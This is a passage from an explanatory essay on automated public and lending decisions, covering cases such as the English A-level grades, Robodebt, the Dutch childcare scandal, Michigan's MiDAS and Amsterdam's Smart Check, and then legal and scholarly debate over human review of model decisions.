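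The calculated grade was lower than the teachers' grade for 39.1 percent of 718,276 A-level entries, or about 281,000. About 25,000 were lower by two grades or more. Nobody knows how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because the students never sat the exams. Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 data and found that in 51 of 55 subjects it put over 90 percent of students within one grade of their real result. But those tests assumed a correct ranking of students, which teachers could not guarantee, and a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

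The evidence is mixed on whether the method favoured richer students, as many people believed. In *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group*, Ofqual reports that at A and A* the calculated grades fell further below the teachers' grades for better-off students than for poorer ones, while at lower grades the reverse was true.

People had supplied the rankings, but hardly anyone looked at individual results before their release. The regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems, but students and their families protested when they saw the results, and all four governments gave way within days. In England each student got the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. This rule was still monotone in rank, because both grades followed the ranking and so the higher of the two did as well.

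### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme could go wrong even when every record was accurate, whereas the faults in Ofqual's rule came mainly from historical data. From July 2015 to November 2019, Robodebt looked for welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The welfare department took a person's yearly income from the tax office. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department divided this figure by 26 to get an income for each fortnight. If the result did not match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

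Averaging gave wrong results because a person's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student works for half the year, earns $13,000, then stops work and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights. She is entitled to the full $500 each time. But averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is $500 a fortnight, which would cut the benefit to $300. The system would therefore demand that she repay $200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,600 in total, although she owes nothing.

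This rule is monotone, since a higher yearly income never leads to a smaller debt. It still fails for anyone with irregular earnings, and enforcing monotonicity would not change its outputs. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the official inquiry, notes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many students and part-time workers do not earn the same amount all year.

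The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called it "neither fair nor legal" and, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, found that removing people from the process had been a key factor in the harm.

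The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government kept using averaging for almost three more years. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford*, its report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

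A smaller case suggests that Australian agencies had not fully learned the lesson. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that an automated system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. The system's rule had been lawful until Parliament gave officials discretion to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling. Nobody changed the software when the law changed, so it went on cancelling payments without anyone exercising that discretion.

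### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people made the decisions that ruined families after software had chosen whom to investigate. The tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and could claim it back later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to staff for review. The model's inputs included whether an applicant was Dutch. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

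Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the officials who reviewed these applications were not told why the model had given a high score. They could see that the system had flagged someone as suspicious but not that nationality had contributed to the score. A reviewer in that position has little basis for correcting the score and may start looking for something to justify it.

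The harshest part of the process was a repayment rule that had nothing to do with machine learning. If parents had failed to pay or document a small part of their own contribution, the tax authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. This rule is also monotone, since a larger missing amount never reduces the debt, but it is grossly disproportionate.

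A fraud team also targeted whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of many of their customers together, so it is hard to say how many families suffered because of the model's risk scores. The government first estimated that the scandal had affected about 26,000 parents, and it has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many lost savings, jobs or homes.

Journalists, the national ombudsman and a lawyer for some of the parents exposed the affair over several years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019, so parents who appealed could win only if the judges rejected the rule itself.

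### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency automated more of the process than the Dutch tax authority did. From October 2013 its computer system, MiDAS, could flag a discrepancy in someone's claim, send a questionnaire, find the person guilty of fraud, issue the notice and collect the money. A federal court described these steps in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS followed fixed decision trees that the agency had written.

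MiDAS treated a person as having committed fraud if they did not answer the questionnaire within 10 days, or 14 if they used paper mail. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also wrote that any mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not determine.

The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, that she had received $7,095 she was not entitled to, and added a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. It had posted the questionnaire to an online account that she said she no longer checked. It wrote to another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, at an address she had left, and later took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk admitted that she had reported the wrong amount, but said it was a mistake.

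The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after lawsuits and press reports had begun to draw attention to them. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the review's early results put the error rate for automatic decisions at 93 percent. The agency then reviewed all the unappealed fraud cases from that period and published the figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

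| How the agency had reached its finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The difference between 85 and 44 percent is not a reliable measure of the benefit of having a person involved, because the agency did not refer cases at random and investigators may have received those with better evidence. The second row is at least as informative as the difference, because it means that thousands of false accusations were made despite some form of human attention. Staff who decided fraud cases used the same decision trees as the computer.

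In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The system often detected a real problem but had no basis for calling it fraud. In other cases, employers had reported wages for a whole quarter, which did not show when people had earned them. The agency later found that they had not earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits. According to an earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, MiDAS spread a quarter's income evenly over its weeks, which is the same error as in Robodebt.

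The full review covered cases involving 49,910 people. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 the state settled a class action for another $20 million, Bridge Michigan reports.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal and tried hard to avoid another one. The city wanted a model to flag new welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

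Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and past benefit claims. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, along with obvious proxies such as postcode. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect and trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. A high score led only to an investigation, so no one would lose money without a person looking at the case. The city also consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the whole idea.

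The first version did not use nationality, but in tests on past cases it still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, and the disparity almost disappeared.

In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on real applications, measuring how many people it flagged, how often it was right, and whether its mistakes affected some groups more than others. The model was again biased, but in a different direction, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also led to more investigations than the caseworkers' own screening without finding more problems, and the city abandoned it.

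Because the pilot was short, the figures for each group are uncertain, and some of this reversal may have been chance. New applicants may also have differed from the people the city had previously investigated. Either explanation makes it hard for a developer who has removed a disparity from old data to promise that it won't return. A wrapper's corrections may look harmless on the training set, but their effects need to be measured again on the people who actually apply.

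Smart Check is the only one of these projects that its owners stopped before it could do large-scale harm. They had decided in advance what to measure and were willing to end the project if the results were poor. Cancelled pilots like this are probably under-reported, since they leave few victims and little to investigate. The city also gave up the chance to find out whether its caseworkers, who continued their own screening, could be fairer.

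### Where the faults lay

The five systems failed for different reasons, and replacing the software would have fixed only some of them.

| System | Rule | Data | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's grades | tied each school to its own past | past results included old inequalities | almost no review of individual results |
| Robodebt | averaged a year's income | yearly totals could be accurate but lacked fortnightly detail | none before many debts went out |
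| Dutch childcare benefits | treated nationality as a risk; demanded full repayment for small faults | included nationality, which the model should not have used | staff did not know the reasons for a score |
| Michigan | treated silence as fraud | quarterly wages, old addresses | often absent; otherwise bound by the same rules |
| Smart Check | no better than caseworkers at finding problems | past cases may not have resembled new ones | present throughout the pilot |

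A monotone constraint addresses only the first column, and only when an output moves in the wrong direction. That fault was not central to any of these inquiries. Two of the worst rules, the averaging in Robodebt and the Dutch repayment rule, were already monotone in the obvious input.

A mistaken rule harms everyone it covers, rather than just the people in one mistaken caseworker's caseload. By late 2016 Robodebt was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, LSJ reports, so each week's delay in stopping it did more harm. Delay would also do harm if a lender set a constraint in the wrong direction. However, an agency can find and undo uniform errors together. Michigan, for example, could recheck every fraud finding from a 22-month period. It would not have known which files to check if a hundred officials had each made a different kind of mistake.

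In the Robodebt, Michigan and Dutch cases, the burden of proof was on the accused, who sometimes needed payslips or receipts that were years old to show they had done nothing wrong. If not replying is treated as an admission of guilt, errors fall mainly on people who have moved house, do not read official email or find forms difficult. A system can discriminate against them without using any personal characteristic as an input, and an audit of its inputs would miss this.

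Few people in Michigan appealed the agency's fraud findings. Of the cases the agency counted from the period, 4,955 (about 7 percent) were settled through appeals and 62,784 were not appealed. When the agency reviewed the unappealed findings, it reversed about 70 percent of them, so the low appeal rate was not a sign that most findings were sound. The notices had not explained why the agency believed the person had acted intentionally, and many people learned of the accusation only after the 30-day deadline.

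A low rate of complaints is therefore no evidence that a system works. To find out whether it does, an organisation should have someone re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions. It should also check whether successful appeals lead to changes in the rule. Australians who successfully challenged income averaging had their own debts corrected, but the department went on averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission recommended publishing more of these tribunal decisions, along with the business rules, so that outsiders could notice a pattern.

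**Pressure to agree with the computer.** A consultant had advised Michigan to let the computer recommend decisions and have an examiner review each one. Under the same proposal, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer, but not to agree with it. The consultant also wanted the agency to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to accuse people of fraud. An examiner working under those conditions would have had good reason to agree with the computer.

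It can even be hard to tell afterwards whether a person was involved. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the computer's log marked them "batch", its label for an automatic step. The log also showed that the stages had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

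## The arguments and the law on replacing human decision makers

In Michigan it was very hard to tell whether a person or a computer had made a decision, and the difference matters in law. Several laws give people extra rights when no person played a real part in a decision about them. Scholars disagree about whether human involvement should matter this much. Some would let a model decide wherever it predicts better than people do. Others want a responsible person behind every decision, and a few reject both positions for certain decisions. Almost all of them write about scoring systems in general, not monotone ones.

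### Letting the better predictor decide

In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes bias from noise in official judgments. Biased judgments err in a consistent direction, while noisy ones vary for no good reason, as when two judges treat the same case differently. An algorithm gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it has no noise, which Sunstein counts as a gain in both accuracy and equal treatment. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he objects that relying on human judges creates a kind of lottery, in which the outcome partly depends on who hears the case. In *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025), the economist who writes Conversable Economist would rather have an algorithm than an unknown judge decide a loved one's bail.

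Models can also expose human biases that nobody had named, as Sunstein argues in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023). One is "Current Offense Bias", in which judges give too much weight to the present charge in bail decisions. The strictest judges also jail many people who are not especially risky. If they jailed only the riskiest, they could achieve the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2 percent as many people, according to Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023). That figure comes from the New York bail simulation, in which no judge used the model.

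A model is also easier to test than a person. An auditor can change an applicant's postcode, run the model again and compare the scores, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Pacific Standard's *Algorithms Are Biased. That Might Help Regulators End Discrimination* reports on a paper in which Sunstein, Jon Kleinberg and two others describe this as an opportunity for regulators. The advantage is still mostly potential, because lenders keep their test results private and, outside mortgages, rarely know an applicant's race.

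Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but argues that it needs empirical and technical qualifications. One problem is that removing noise can make an error more persistent. For repeated judgments of the same applicant,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose loan officers are right on average about every applicant, but their scores vary by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Their mean squared error is 100. A model is exactly right about nine tenths of applicants and 25 points too low for the other tenth, who all live in one postcode. Its mean squared error is 0.1 × 25², or 62.5, so it is the better predictor. But everyone in that postcode now gets a score 25 points too low every time, at every lender that buys the score. With the officers, a person who was unlucky at one bank could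 have tried another.

### Keeping a responsible person

Judges, welfare workers and other officials must apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to each person's circumstances. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, explains that many people want officials to keep some discretion because public policies often have vague or conflicting goals and a rule written in advance cannot cover every case. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws in human judgment don't show that a machine would be an improvement.

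In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells a case that shows the appeal of this view. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one person investigated it. A monotone guarantee would not have helped her, because it concerns how a score responds to recorded facts, not whether those facts are true.

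A monotone model also can't account for circumstances that aren't among its inputs. Suppose two applicants have each missed three payments, one through carelessness and the other while in hospital. If they match on every recorded input, the model must give them the same score. If it is monotone in missed payments, it also can't score the hospital patient above an otherwise identical applicant who missed two. A loan officer could read a letter from the hospital and make an exception. The lender could add an input for illness, and the constraint would then apply only between people with the same entry, but the lender can't foresee every misfortune.

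People are no longer the only ones who can offer discretion, because a language model can read the letter too. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and recommend a ruling. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the department would investigate if the referee disagreed with the AI. The wrapper's guarantee does not cover letters and transcripts, because its solver searches over a fixed list of numerical inputs.

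Nevada's plan also shows that a signature can be weak evidence of responsibility. The referee would have little time to check the model's written reasons before signing them, and disagreeing would cause more trouble than agreeing. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) puts more weight on what the affected person can do, and argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside regulation of whole systems.

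### Doubts about a right to a human decision

Huq considers the main justifications for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports such a right in general. He first argues that every machine decision has some human element, because people choose the type of model, the training data and the outcome to predict. Supporters of the right must therefore want a person to act after the machine has classified someone, and they need to show why that moment matters.

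In his view, accuracy is not the reason, because reviewers tend to add more errors than they remove. His main example is federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines, a simple pen-and-paper algorithm, advisory rather than binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence that discretion can add noise, but weaker evidence that it adds error, because there is no correct sentence to compare a judge's decision with.

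A narrower right might cover only people the machine has refused, or only those who narrowly missed the cut-off. Huq objects that undeserving applicants will appeal as well as deserving ones, and that reviewers can't easily tell them apart. Each mistaken reversal does harm, for example by using up a benefit that could have gone to someone in need. Wealth and education may also be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for human treatment that goes mainly to the well-off while everyone else deals with machines.

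If the law lists the facts that count, a person gains nothing by bringing a new fact to a human reviewer. If an important fact is missing from the model, Huq would add it for everyone rather than correct one case at a time. In the hospital example, that would help patients who never write a letter. But someone has to discover that the fact is missing, often through individual complaints, which are one of the main ways to find out. Huq accepts that human review could help diagnose faults in this way.

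Another argument for human judgment is that a model judges people by what similar people did. Huq responds with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine tenths of the time. Someone who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on what the screen was showing, while someone guessing blue from another room has only the odds. Odds are good enough for predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. They are less suitable for deciding whether someone committed a past act, because a penalty based on them does not depend on what the person did and so won't deter anyone. Huq still doubts that this supports an individual right, since deterrence is the state's interest. That seems to overlook the interest an innocent person accused of fraud has in being judged on their own conduct.

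Dignity is not clearly a reason to prefer human decision makers either. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese defends Huq's view and quotes his point that a hurried hearing before a powerful stranger can be humiliating. Some people may prefer to have a machine decide. Shany (2023) instead asks how campaigners and lawmakers have justified new human rights in the past. The criteria include moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support, so a right to a human decision might gain acceptance without the single general justification that Huq looks for.

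Huq tentatively suggests a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human one. He excludes decisions with an ethical component, and those for which there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict. The machine would have to meet industry standards, avoid flawed training data and respect due process, privacy and equality. Much of this is sensible, but an applicant can't check any of it from a refusal letter. The right would offer little protection unless an outside body could inspect the model and its results.

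### Refusing to predict individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reject the premise that better predictions lead to better decisions. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A monotone credit model fits this definition, but Robodebt does not because it applied a fixed rule to past income.

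They illustrate the problem with an imaginary US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a test of predicted accident risk. Neighbourhood and wealth strongly predict the risk, so poorer teenagers are at a disadvantage, and families move house to improve their children's scores. The developers trained the model on speeding violations because accidents were too rare, so it works less well than promised. Teenagers who fail don't know why and can't appeal effectively.

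From past controversies, Wang and colleagues draw seven objections and apply them to eight systems in use. One is that a prediction does not show what to do. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A lender's decision does affect the outcome, since a higher interest rate can make a borrower more likely to default. The other objections are:

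- The model predicts a stand-in, such as arrests, for what people care about.
- The training data differ from the people it will score.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Changing the algorithm can't remove the causes of differences between groups.
- Proper appeals use up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to improve their scores.

Monotonicity helps with only some of this. It makes appeals a little easier, because an applicant knows which way each constrained input moves the score. It can also remove perverse incentives, such as a penalty for paying bills sooner, but it can create others. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant. It would have favored patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age, giving patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

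The evidence for the seven objections is uneven across the eight systems. For Upstart's credit model, Wang and colleagues have concrete evidence for only one, the limits to prediction, and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other six. They attribute such gaps largely to secrecy and a lack of research. The gaps are a fair reason to ask lenders for more information, but they don't show that the model has all seven faults.

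Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify these systems before using them, and more strongly where the stakes are high, people have little choice, or the decision imposes a burden. A loan is an opportunity, and borrowers can usually try another lender, so lending systems need less justification than those used for pretrial detention. The 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write that it fails "on its own terms".

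Their argument is weakest on what would replace the model. A loan officer also predicts who will repay, usually from less data, and several of the seven objections apply to the officer too. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Both can be monotone. In a lottery, people below the standard have no chance and everyone who meets it has the same chance, so a better record never lowers a person's chance. A lottery seems reasonable for college places, where small differences in predicted grades mean little. In lending, it would give loans to more people who can't repay them, which harms those borrowers as well as the lender.

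### False assurance from human oversight

Green objects to relying on a person to make a doubtful model acceptable. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise that staff may depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. The research he reviews suggests that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

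Oversight can then do harm by giving officials "a false sense of security" about a bad system. It also moves blame from the people who chose the system to those who operate it. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they had chosen to use it.

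He also finds a contradiction in how courts rely on oversight. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, as long as the score was not the determining factor. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. If a score may only support decisions a judge would reach anyway, it can't improve them.

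Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He says officials who don't trust a model without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

This is a better answer to a biased model than asking a loan officer to spot the bias. But it goes too far if it leaves no one to correct mistakes in individual cases. Catherine Taylor was wrongly flagged, an error that an evaluation of the whole system could easily have missed. A private lender also has no equivalent of democratic approval, although a regulator could ask it for the same evidence.

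### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

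Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It still applies when a person signs whatever the computer recommends, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that the law gives no way to judge the quality of a review. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. An organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has a reason to encourage overrides, even if they make its decisions worse.

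The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. A credit agency that sells wrapped scores could therefore be making the decision in law, even if a loan officer signs every refusal.

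In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose.

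Monotonicity makes such explanations simpler, but explaining the procedure actually used would also mean explaining the wrapper, and the lower envelope can produce a strange reason for a refusal. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 0.70, an applicant earning $40,000 would get a loan on the network's own score but is refused under the lower envelope. The true reason is that an imaginary applicant who earned more would have scored below the cut-off. The upper envelope never causes a refusal, because it only raises scores.

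Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act does not give applicants a right to a human decision. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and disregard or reverse it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

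Lenders do not have to comply yet. These duties were set to apply to credit scoring from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. The duties were delayed partly because providers lacked technical standards to follow. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

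The Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A lender that adds a wrapper to an old model in 2028 might therefore bring the model under the Act, but it is unclear whether correcting a model's outputs counts as a significant change in its design.

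### Looser rules in Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. They generally allow significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

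For an ordinary loan, the EU and British regimes differ less than they appear to. An EU lender can often rely on the contract exception or on consent, and must then offer similar safeguards. The British change matters more to organisations that could not use those exceptions. One objection to both regimes is that they leave the applicant to ask for a human review, and those who most need one may be the least likely to ask.

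California's privacy regulator adopted its own rules in 2025 and gave businesses until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. A business must notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request, and generally let them opt out. The business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

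Unlike Article 22, the Californian rules define human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The rules will matter less to lenders than to employers and landlords, because California's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law.

### Dividing decisions between people and models

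A lender can combine a model with human review in several ways. It could approve high scorers automatically and have a person consider everyone else. It could send a person only the borderline cases, or let the model decide every case and have a person hear appeals.

An invented example shows how these arrangements differ. A model refuses 400 applicants, of whom 160 would have repaid and 240 would have defaulted. Reviewers approve half of the applicants they see who would repay and a tenth of those who would default. As in the Taiwanese credit-card example, a default costs five times the profit on a good loan. The last column is in units of that profit and excludes the cost of staff time.

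| Which refusals a person reviews | Files | Good borrowers approved | Defaulters approved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 400 | 80 | 24 | −40 |
| The 100 nearest the cut-off, 70 of them good borrowers | 100 | 35 | 3 | 20 |
| 80 appeals, if 50 come from good borrowers | 80 | 25 | 3 | 10 |
| 80 appeals, if who appeals has nothing to do with merit | 80 | 16 | 4.8 | −8 |

Reviewing every refusal gets loans to the most good borrowers who were wrongly refused, but it loses money because it also approves the most people who default. This is Huq's point about the losses from mistaken reversals. A public agency might accept that loss if a wrongful refusal would leave someone without food or housing.

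Having a person make every refusal works only if that person reconsiders the case. If officers nearly always follow the score, the lender is paying for reviews that change little, and EU law may still treat the decisions as automated. An upper envelope makes automatic approval riskier because it can spread one falsely high score to many applicants whose files nobody then checks.

Borderline review does best in the example, but it misses the model's largest errors. If a model gives everyone in one postcode a score of zero, none of them is close enough to the cut-off to be reviewed. The lender should therefore also review a random sample of refusals from further below the cut-off.

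A lender could also use the two envelopes to choose which cases a person reviews. It would approve an applicant if the lower envelope reaches the cut-off, refuse if the upper envelope falls short, and send everyone else to a person. Neither envelope falls as income rises, so a higher income can never move an applicant from approval to review or from review to refusal. In the earlier example, with a cut-off of 0.70, the lender would refuse the applicant at an income of $30,000 and send the case to a person at $40,000 or $50,000. Sivaraman and colleagues did not propose this rule, and nobody seems to have tested it.

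This rule finds cases where the model's scores are inconsistent, not cases where they are biased. In the worked example with two postcodes, it would send Group P's applicants with two and three years in work to a person, but nobody from Group Q, because Q's scores have no dips. If the reviewers approved everyone they saw, P's approval rate would rise to 75 percent and Q's would stay at 25.

Of these arrangements, only appeals let applicants choose whether a person looks at their case. Applicants can supply information that the model lacks, such as a letter from a hospital, but the example shows that the results depend heavily on who appeals. A lender can improve the mix of people who appeal by explaining refusals clearly, asking whether anything important is missing and making appeals easy to file. The reviewer needs the power to override the score and enough time to use it.
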